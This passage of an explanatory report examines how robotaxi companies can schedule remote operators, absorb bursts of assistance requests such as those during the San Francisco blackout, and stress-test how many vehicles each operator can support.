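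We can learn more about spacing from the eight successes, although the test made delays easy. Customers had no delivery times, and vehicles could return up to 20% later than the slowest vehicle in the plan with human drivers only. A taxi passenger who is already waiting would mind a delayed departure. Freight is also less flexible than it seems. As Madadi and colleagues note, remote driving could free truck schedules from the driver's need for rest and sleep, but trucks would still have to fit in with terminals, ports and customers.

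Hu and Samaranayake also consider letting a vehicle slow down on a main road so that it reaches a local street when an operator is free. Slowing down can remove overlaps that delaying departure can't, because it changes the spacing partway through a trip. They acknowledge that slow vehicles could block main roads.

Finding the best plan is hard here as well. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that can do every task alone but finish sooner with an operator's help. An exact solver took about 8 seconds to schedule two robots with eight tasks each, and 296 seconds for three robots with 15 tasks each. A faster method in the paper repeatedly assigns help to whichever robot will finish last. When that stops improving the schedule, it looks for points where the operator is idle, waiting for a robot to reach its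 next assisted task, and helps that robot earlier. In simulations it outperformed simpler methods that only took the best next step.

Both studies assume that the length of every task is known. Real interaction times vary, so one unexpectedly long request would disrupt the schedule, as traffic does. A company could recalculate the schedule during the day, which is one reason to prefer a fast method to an exact one.

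### Making room at motorway merges

Vehicles can also avoid needing the operator at all. In the motorway model by Hickert and colleagues, software decides whether a merge needs a supervisor by calculating how far each vehicle could travel in the next few seconds at full acceleration. A car at 30 metres per second that can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared could cover 30 × 5 + ½ × 1 × 5² = 162.5 metres in five seconds. If both that car and the merging vehicle could reach the merge point within that window, a supervisor steps in. The model uses a window of five to eight seconds, based on how long people need to take control safely.

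This rule is cautious, so it triggers many interventions that prove unnecessary. If an automated vehicle on the motorway shares its planned path, the software needs to consider only that path instead of every position the vehicle could reach. A cooperative vehicle also changes speed to leave a gap at the merge point, which holds back the human-driven cars behind it.

To estimate the benefit, let d be the share of the road from which a human-driven car could reach the merge point in time, and let S be the number of cooperative vehicles. If all positions are random, the chance that a particular human-driven car triggers an intervention is at most

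(1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)) / (S + 1)

With d at 10%, this is 10% with no cooperative vehicles and 7.8% with five, a reduction of 22%. If human-driven cars tend to bunch behind cooperative ones, the reduction is about 44% with five cooperative vehicles and 68% with fifteen.

The effect on the supervisors is far larger. When 30% of vehicles were automated, a team of fixed size left almost one in ten of the merges that needed supervision uncovered if the vehicles did not cooperate, and one in a million if they did. Modest reductions in demand can have such a large effect because an overlap big enough to occupy the whole team is much rarer when the average load is lower. In the earlier example with 21 supervisors, reducing the average number of simultaneous merges from ten to five lowers the unsupervised share from about one in 1,100 to one in 16 million.

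These calculations are for a single-lane ring road with free-flowing traffic, and they assume that cooperative vehicles always make room. Hickert and colleagues leave it to future simulations to estimate how much the braking would slow other traffic. For cooperative vehicles to reach 30% of traffic, rival companies' vehicles would also have to cooperate with one another. The main advantage of cooperation over timed departures is that vehicles adjust to one another at the merge, so a delay earlier in the trip doesn't matter.

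The same study estimates that one supervisor could handle merges for 18 vehicles even without cooperation, because a 15-mile motorway trip at 50 mph takes 18 minutes and one merge takes one minute of the supervisor's time. Including driving on other roads raises the estimate to as many as 52 vehicles. Both estimates assume, as the fan-out formula does, that merges follow one another without gaps or overlaps, so one supervisor could not safely handle that many vehicles unless someone scheduled the merges.

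### Operators who follow a schedule

Every schedule described so far assumes that the operator can turn to whichever vehicle comes next without losing efficiency. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this assumption in two experiments with 30 people each (*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*). Participants directed simulated robots through a building to find victims and also had to rescue robots that broke down.

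In the first experiment, each person directed six robots under three conditions: no alarms, a list of every broken robot from which the operator could choose, and a single alarm at a time in order of arrival. All breakdowns were equally difficult, so the two alarm displays should have worked equally well. Participants found about the same number of victims in all three conditions. With the full list, they took a total of 933 seconds to turn to broken robots, compared with 1,120 seconds with single alarms and 1,210 without any. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. Participants with the full list were also significantly quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view than those with single alarms.

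The second experiment used eight robots and breakdowns that took different amounts of time to fix. A new display always showed the breakdown that was quickest to fix. According to queueing theory, taking the shortest job first completes the most jobs in a given time, so the display should have beaten the operators' own choices unless they followed the same rule.

| | Operator chooses | Quickest first | Order of arrival |
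|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns fixed | 17.8 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Victims marked wrongly | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

Operators who chose which robot to attend to fixed slightly more breakdowns than those who followed the theoretically best order, though the study does not report a significant difference. They also missed more victims, perhaps because choosing robots distracted them from the search, and reported more frustration. Scheduling operators' attention therefore brought some benefit, but less than the theory predicted.

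Lewis and colleagues suggest that people lose time when software sends them to a robot they did not choose, as Olsen and Goodrich had warned. The assigned order may also have conflicted with what operators wanted to do, and they may have partly ignored it. The experiments can't separate these explanations. Remote assistants in a pool do not have a second task like searching for victims, so they may lose less by not choosing which vehicle to help.

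The quickest-first rule would also be risky on the road because it ignores how long each request can wait. It would put a simple confirmation ahead of a blocked-road request even if the blocked vehicle was standing on rail tracks.

Better information might make it easier for operators to switch between vehicles. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes software that uses compact messages from vehicles to identify those likely to need an operator and to explain each one's situation quickly. An operator who received that explanation a minute before a vehicle reached a difficult junction could use the minute to prepare, if no other vehicle needed help.

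## Limiting and absorbing bursts of requests

A fleet manager can spread out the requests it expects by timing them carefully, but a power cut may set off hundreds within a few minutes. A company can limit the size of such a burst in advance and prepare its vehicles and staff for the requests that still arrive.

Much of the published advice comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) drew on visits to two operations centres and on practice in fields such as aviation, nursing and cybersecurity for *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations Centers*. They did not test their recommendations on remote assistants, and they say that experiments on overload are still needed.

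### Before the event

A storm forecast may give a company hours to take vehicles off the road. Withdrawing half the fleet roughly halves the burst, but it also cancels rides when the storm misses. If one warning in three is correct, the company cuts service on three evenings for each burst it reduces. It also has to act early, because the vehicles need clear streets to return to their depots.

A company can limit the damage from a faulty software update by releasing it to part of the fleet first. Rudin and colleagues warn that retraining an AI model can produce entirely new behaviour, and recommend comparing performance before and after each release. If 150 of 3,000 vehicles get the update first, a fault that stops every updated vehicle causes 150 requests instead of 3,000. However, a fault that shows up only on flooded roads will go unnoticed in a dry week, and a staggered release delays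 urgent fixes.

Rudin and colleagues suggest using several mobile networks or adding a satellite link. A vehicle on a weak backup link could send only basic data, such as its position and speed. It would stay in contact, but an assistant might not have the images needed to give advice.

Backup links help most when they fail independently. Suppose each of two links is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from a shared power supply, both are down together for more than nine hours a year.

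Companies that assign vehicles to particular operators can also choose which vehicles to group together. Suppose eight operators serve eight regions, with eight vehicles in each, and a request takes two minutes on average. If each operator has one region and a storm stops every vehicle in one of them, that region's operator receives eight requests. The last vehicle waits 14 minutes on average, while the other seven operators may be idle. If each operator instead has one vehicle from every region, the same storm leads to one request per operator, and each operator who is free can answer at once.

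| Regions per operator | Operators who receive requests | Requests for each | Average wait of the last vehicle in each queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | None |

A pool has the same effect as full mixing.

Operators who cover many regions know each one less well. Rudin and colleagues recommend training assistants on the areas they serve, so that they know the roadworks, traffic patterns and places with a poor signal. If unfamiliar streets lengthened the average request from two minutes to three, each vehicle in a fully mixed group would be moving again after three minutes on average in the storm, while a regional operator would need 16 minutes to clear all eight. But on an ordinary day, 42% of requests would wait more than two minutes, up from 22%. Giving each operator four regions would preserve more local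 knowledge and still keep the average wait of the last vehicle to two minutes.

Mixing doesn't help when a failure affects every region. If a software fault stopped all 64 vehicles, each operator would receive eight requests under any of these arrangements, and the last vehicle in each queue would wait 14 minutes on average.

### At the vehicle

Some requests are only for approval of what the vehicle already plans to do. Rudin and colleagues give the example of crossing a double yellow line to pass a vehicle blocking the road. A company that has tested this manoeuvre extensively may let the software do it without approval, while another company with the same vehicles may keep the request as a precaution. Rudin and colleagues therefore advise against judging fleets by how often they request help, since the fleet that does so more often may be safer.

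Before a company drops a confirmation, it needs to know how many mistakes that confirmation catches. Suppose the software would wrongly enter a dark junction once in 10,000 crossings, and assistants would catch nine in ten of those mistakes. Over 7,000 crossings, the number Waymo reported for the San Francisco blackout, dropping every confirmation would add about 0.6 wrong entries on average. The company would have to weigh that risk against the harm from delays. It would need about 30,000 crossings without a mistake to be 95% confident that the software's true error rate was below one in 10,000.

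Dropping confirmations only when the queue is long would be risky, because a vehicle that needs approval when few requests are waiting probably needs it at least as much during a blackout.

A vehicle can also request help before it has to stop. At 25 mph, a request sent 200 metres before a junction gives the operator 18 seconds. Many of Waymo's typical answers take seconds and would arrive in time, but 18 seconds' notice hardly shortens a five-minute wait in a backlog. Requesting help much earlier would produce more false alarms, which take operators' time from vehicles that have already stopped. Rudin and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which pilots preferred ten minutes' warning of a possible collision to six. Conditions at a city junction change much faster, so the best warning time for a robotaxi is probably far shorter.

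If a request goes unanswered, where the vehicle waits matters most. Smith has long argued that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a vehicle that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3 (a system that still relies on a person to take over) rather than level 4.

Rudin and colleagues propose a "soft stop" for high-speed roads. The vehicle slows gradually while an assistant studies the scene, and pulls over if no command arrives within a safe time. In *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, a set of workshop slides on blackouts and other failures, Pimentel and Guska (2026) also call for fallback rules for when an expected reply does not arrive. Neither source reports a road test of these ideas.

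If each request takes two minutes to handle, the burst limit from the earlier section on correlated failures rises from two vehicles per operator when the vehicles can wait two minutes to 16 when they can wait half an hour. But 30 robotaxis looking for a safe place to wait on the same few streets may not all find one. A company therefore has to know how many such places each district has and how many will be free in an emergency.

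On the evening of the blackout, Waymo suspended service and then told its cars to pull over and park. A car that started looking for a parking place by itself after a minute without an answer to its request would not have to wait for that instruction.

### At the control centre

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the San Francisco stoppages an "operational management failure", according to Fortune. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. If he is right, the control centre needs better ways to handle bursts of requests, in addition to better vehicles.

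The first task is to notice when many requests have the same cause. Rudin and colleagues recommend tracking queue length in near real time. When it jumps, managers can add assistants, take vehicles off the road or change the order of requests. But queue length alone does not show why the requests increased, so the software also has to compare where they came from and why they were made.

Suppose a city's robotaxis normally average two requests about dark signals every ten minutes, arriving at random. Ten or more would arrive in the same ten minutes by chance only two or three times a year, so an alarm set at ten would rarely go off without a real outage. Someone would still have to act on the alarm. On 20 December, Waymo detected the first dark signals about five hours before requests surged.

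#### Answering once for a group

If 300 vehicles send the same question and each answer takes 30 seconds, answering them separately takes agents a total of 150 minutes. Having two people spend five minutes checking the situation and sending one answer to all 300 takes ten minutes of staff time.

Waymo says it can now do something similar. Wang reports that Chinmay Jain told San Francisco supervisors in March 2026 that the company can send instructions to the whole fleet in a regionwide outage, so that cars at dark signals do not need to contact remote assistance. In its blog post after the blackout, Waymo promised to give the cars information about outages and to revise its confirmation rules. These changes address the cause Waymo gave for the backlog, but the company has not said how many requests they would have prevented on 20 December. They would also do little in a flood or a network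 failure.

A group answer removes a burst of requests, but it can spread one mistake to every vehicle that receives it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, whether it goes to one vehicle or to many. If assistants answer 300 requests separately and their mistakes are independent, an average of 0.3 answers per burst are wrong, and three or more are wrong in only about one burst in 280. With a group answer, the average is still 0.3, but all 300 vehicles get the wrong answer in one burst in 1,000.

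During the blackout, for example, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, according to Waymo. An instruction to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong there unless the car also recognised the officer. Pimentel and Guska list a similar danger for a single car, in which a remote operator reports that a red light is green.

A company could limit the damage from a wrong group answer by sending it to a few vehicles first and watching what happens. It could also restrict the answer to a small area, make it expire after a few minutes and require a second person to approve it. Each vehicle should still check its surroundings before it moves.

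#### Closing areas and ranking requests

A control centre can tell vehicles to stay out of the affected streets. If 20 robotaxis enter a blacked-out district every minute, a ten-minute delay in closing it adds 200 vehicles that may need help. Rudin and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes to send a closure to the fleet and how many vehicles enter the area anyway. They single out vehicles already inside or about to enter when the closure takes effect. A closure does not get those vehicles out, so they may still need an operator.

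The remaining requests need a sensible order. The next table lists four requests that reach one operator at the same moment, in the order the software received them. Each takes two minutes.

| Vehicle's position | Tolerable wait | Wait in order of receipt | Wait when ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide shoulder | 30 minutes | None | 6 minutes |
| Bus lane, nothing behind | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
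| Traffic lane, two robotaxis stuck behind | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Rail tracks | 30 seconds | 6 minutes | None |

If the operator answers requests in the order they arrive, the vehicle on the rail tracks waits far too long. Ranking the requests by tolerable wait gets all four vehicles help in time. The vehicles in the bus lane and the traffic lane have the same limit, so the operator first helps the one that is blocking two others. This frees three vehicles two minutes sooner but makes one wait two minutes longer.

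When equally long requests arrive together, answering the one with the shortest tolerable wait first minimizes the longest overrun of any vehicle's limit. If more requests arrive later, the software should rank vehicles by the time each has left, so that those already waiting move up the list. If the burst is too large, some vehicles will wait too long in any order, as when four vehicles are on rail tracks and need four operators at once.

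Waymo told supervisors that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems and had given its emergency hotline staff more training, according to SFCTA. In its summary, the agency does not explain how the system ranks problems. The ranking could matter for both the hotline and the cars, because both had long queues during the blackout.

### Handling requests in parallel

Experimental evidence supports the idea that better controls can shorten each request. In the ROADS study, Colley and colleagues tested how well people could guide one to four simulated vehicles at once past road works. With path planning, the operator chose from routes the vehicle suggested. With waypoint guidance, the operator clicked points along a route, and with trajectory guidance, the operator drew the route by dragging the mouse.

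Each of the 23 participants tried every combination of interface and number of requests once, for 12 trials and 30 requests in all. The requests in a trial arrived together, and the participant had 120 seconds to clear them. Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres, and its software had planned the first 200. Participants could watch two vehicles at once but guide only one. The system could display seven requests, but the researchers used at most four because pilot tests showed that four were already highly demanding.

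| Condition | Mean workload score, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One request | 5.5 |
| Two requests | 7.8 |
| Three requests | 8.9 |
| Four requests | 9.5 |
| Path planning | 6.1 |
| Waypoint guidance | 8.0 |
| Trajectory guidance | 9.7 |

Participants' self-rated workload rose with the number of requests and was lowest with path planning. The interface also affected how many requests they missed. With four requests, participants who had to draw routes fell much further behind than those using the other two interfaces. Path planning also left vehicles unattended for the least time, whatever the number of requests.

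The difference probably comes partly from the number of inputs each method requires. At the standard zoom level, an operator needed at least three inputs to get a vehicle through with path planning, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn routes.

Participants were less accurate with several vehicles than with one, but accuracy did not fall steadily as requests were added. An index of how far each vehicle strayed from the middle of its lane rose from 100 with one request to 117 with two and 134 with three, then fell to 125 with four.

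Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. They narrow this to two, saying that satisfaction peaked there, but they treat lower satisfaction scores as better in one place and higher scores as better in another. The results for workload and missed requests are firmer evidence.

Participants looked at the list of waiting requests only a few percent of the time, so a ranking shown only in such a list might go unnoticed. One participant asked for a display that would switch to the most urgent vehicle after a brief warning, but the researchers did not test one.

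The study supports giving operators suggested routes, at least when the vehicle can find a good one. In the simulation, operators always had at least one correct path to choose. On a flooded street, every suggested route could be wrong, so the researchers recommend keeping waypoint guidance as a backup. The participants were also young (24 on average) and worked in short trials without network delay, so they may have performed better than tired assistants would in the sixth hour of a storm.

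### How quickly extra staff can help

A company can keep reserve operators in the same centre, get help from a distant centre, or call in a surge team from home. To compare these options, suppose ten operators receive 120 requests at once. Each request takes two minutes, so the operators clear five a minute. Ten more people would double that rate once they started work. The joining times in this table are invented.

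| Extra ten operators | Time to join | Time to clear all 120 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 24 minutes |
| Reserve in the same centre | 1 minute | 12.5 minutes |
| Distant centre | 5 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Surge team from home | 60 minutes | 24 minutes |

The surge team arrives after the work is finished, but it is more useful in a long event. If seven requests a minute keep arriving for four hours, the original ten operators fall behind by two a minute and have 480 requests waiting at the end. A surge team that joins after an hour finds 120 waiting and helps clear them in 40 minutes. If a distant centre started helping after five minutes, the backlog would stay at or below about ten.

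Reserve operators are paid to wait on quiet days unless they have other work that they can drop at once. Rudin and colleagues recommend floating staff, modelled on a team of nurses at UCLA Health, a hospital group in California. Those nurses go to departments that match their skills and train to cover others. Floaters at a robotaxi company could move between remote assistance and customer support. However, a blackout may fill both the hotline and the request queue, and one person cannot answer both at the same time.

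A distant centre can keep working when a disaster cuts power or closes roads near the fleet. Waymo's assistants are in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, so a power cut in San Francisco need not stop them. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned whether San Francisco should depend on people in the Philippines to assess an emergency in the city. His concern about local knowledge is reasonable, but moving every assistant to San Francisco would expose them to the same earthquakes as the cars.

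Staff at a distant centre can help quickly only if they use the same tools, hold the right certificates and have time to spare. Rudin and colleagues advise companies to use the same systems at every site and to have experienced local staff brief those taking over. They also describe a "follow the sun" schedule, in which centres in different time zones each work during their local daytime. This avoids night shifts but may leave the other centres closed when a burst arrives.

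Surge teams need regular practice because they rarely do the job. Rudin and colleagues recommend training staff to handle several incidents at once, since the right response to a combination may differ from the right response to each incident alone. None of the sources measures how quickly people who assist only occasionally return to full speed.

Adding remote operators also does not help when a car needs someone on the street to move it. If each retrieval took 30 minutes, five crews would need more than six hours to deal with the 63 cars retrieved during the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported that one idea at the March hearing was for Waymo to work with companies such as DoorDash, whose delivery workers could help stalled robotaxis. Extra local helpers could shorten the total retrieval time if they could reach the cars.

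### A stress test for fleet size

Regulators already have a model for testing how many vehicles one person can supervise. Rudin and colleagues describe American rules for commercial drones, under which a company proposes its own number of aircraft per pilot and must then show that it can operate safely with that number across the full range of conditions, including bad weather. A similar test for robotaxis should include bursts of requests. If a company only added vehicles on ordinary days until something went wrong, it could overestimate how many one operator can supervise in a storm.

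The test is to take a credible event and work out how many vehicles would request help, how many operators would be free, and how long the vehicles could wait. Let *N* be the number of vehicles in the fleet, *c* the number of operators on duty, and *f* the share of vehicles that the event causes to request help. Let *a* be the share of one operator's time that each vehicle takes up on an ordinary day.

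Each free operator can start k requests in time, where k is 1 + TW / IT, rounded down. As before, TW is the tolerable wait and IT the interaction time, but both must be the values expected during the event. On average, a × N operators are already busy when it begins. The fleet passes the test if

f × N ≤ k × (c − a × N)

so the largest fleet is

N = c × k / (f + a × k)

Suppose ten operators are on duty and each vehicle normally takes up 6.25% of one operator's time, as in the running example. A storm causes 30% of the fleet to request help. Each request takes five minutes and each vehicle can wait ten minutes, so k is 3. The limit is then 30 / (0.3 + 0.1875), or 61 vehicles. The earlier calculation, which assumed independent failures, gave a limit of 134 for the same number of operators.

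The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Fleet limit |
|---|---|
| None | 61 |
| Vehicles find places where they can wait 30 minutes | 94 |
| Ordinary requests become ten times rarer | 93 |
| Five reserve operators join at once | 92 |
| Group answers halve the number of requests | 88 |
| Better controls halve the time per request | 81 |
| The event affects the whole fleet | 25 |

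Making ordinary requests rarer helps because more operators are free when a burst arrives, but even with no ordinary requests, the limit would be only 100 vehicles.

Like the earlier burst limit, the figure of 61 is based on averages, so the last vehicle still waits too long in nearly half of such bursts. If interaction times are exponentially distributed, the company would have to cut the fleet to about 50 vehicles to reduce that share to about 5%.

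A calculation like this shows which assumptions matter, but a company should also test them in a drill. It could replay the requests from a past blackout to the staff on an ordinary shift, without telling them when the drill would start. The drill should include hotline calls and requests that need special certificates. The company could then repeat it with one network down or a wrong group answer. In each drill, the company should check what share of vehicles waited too long.

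Koopman argues that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that a company can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Smith calls for emergency planning that allows for lost communications and for overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews. An earthquake could cause all of these at once, so a test of readiness should combine them.

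The company should run the test for each kind of event and use the lowest limit that applies on a given day. In this example, it could operate 134 vehicles in calm weather and reduce the fleet to 50 when forecasters expect a storm. Earthquakes can't be forecast, so any limit based on them has to apply every day.
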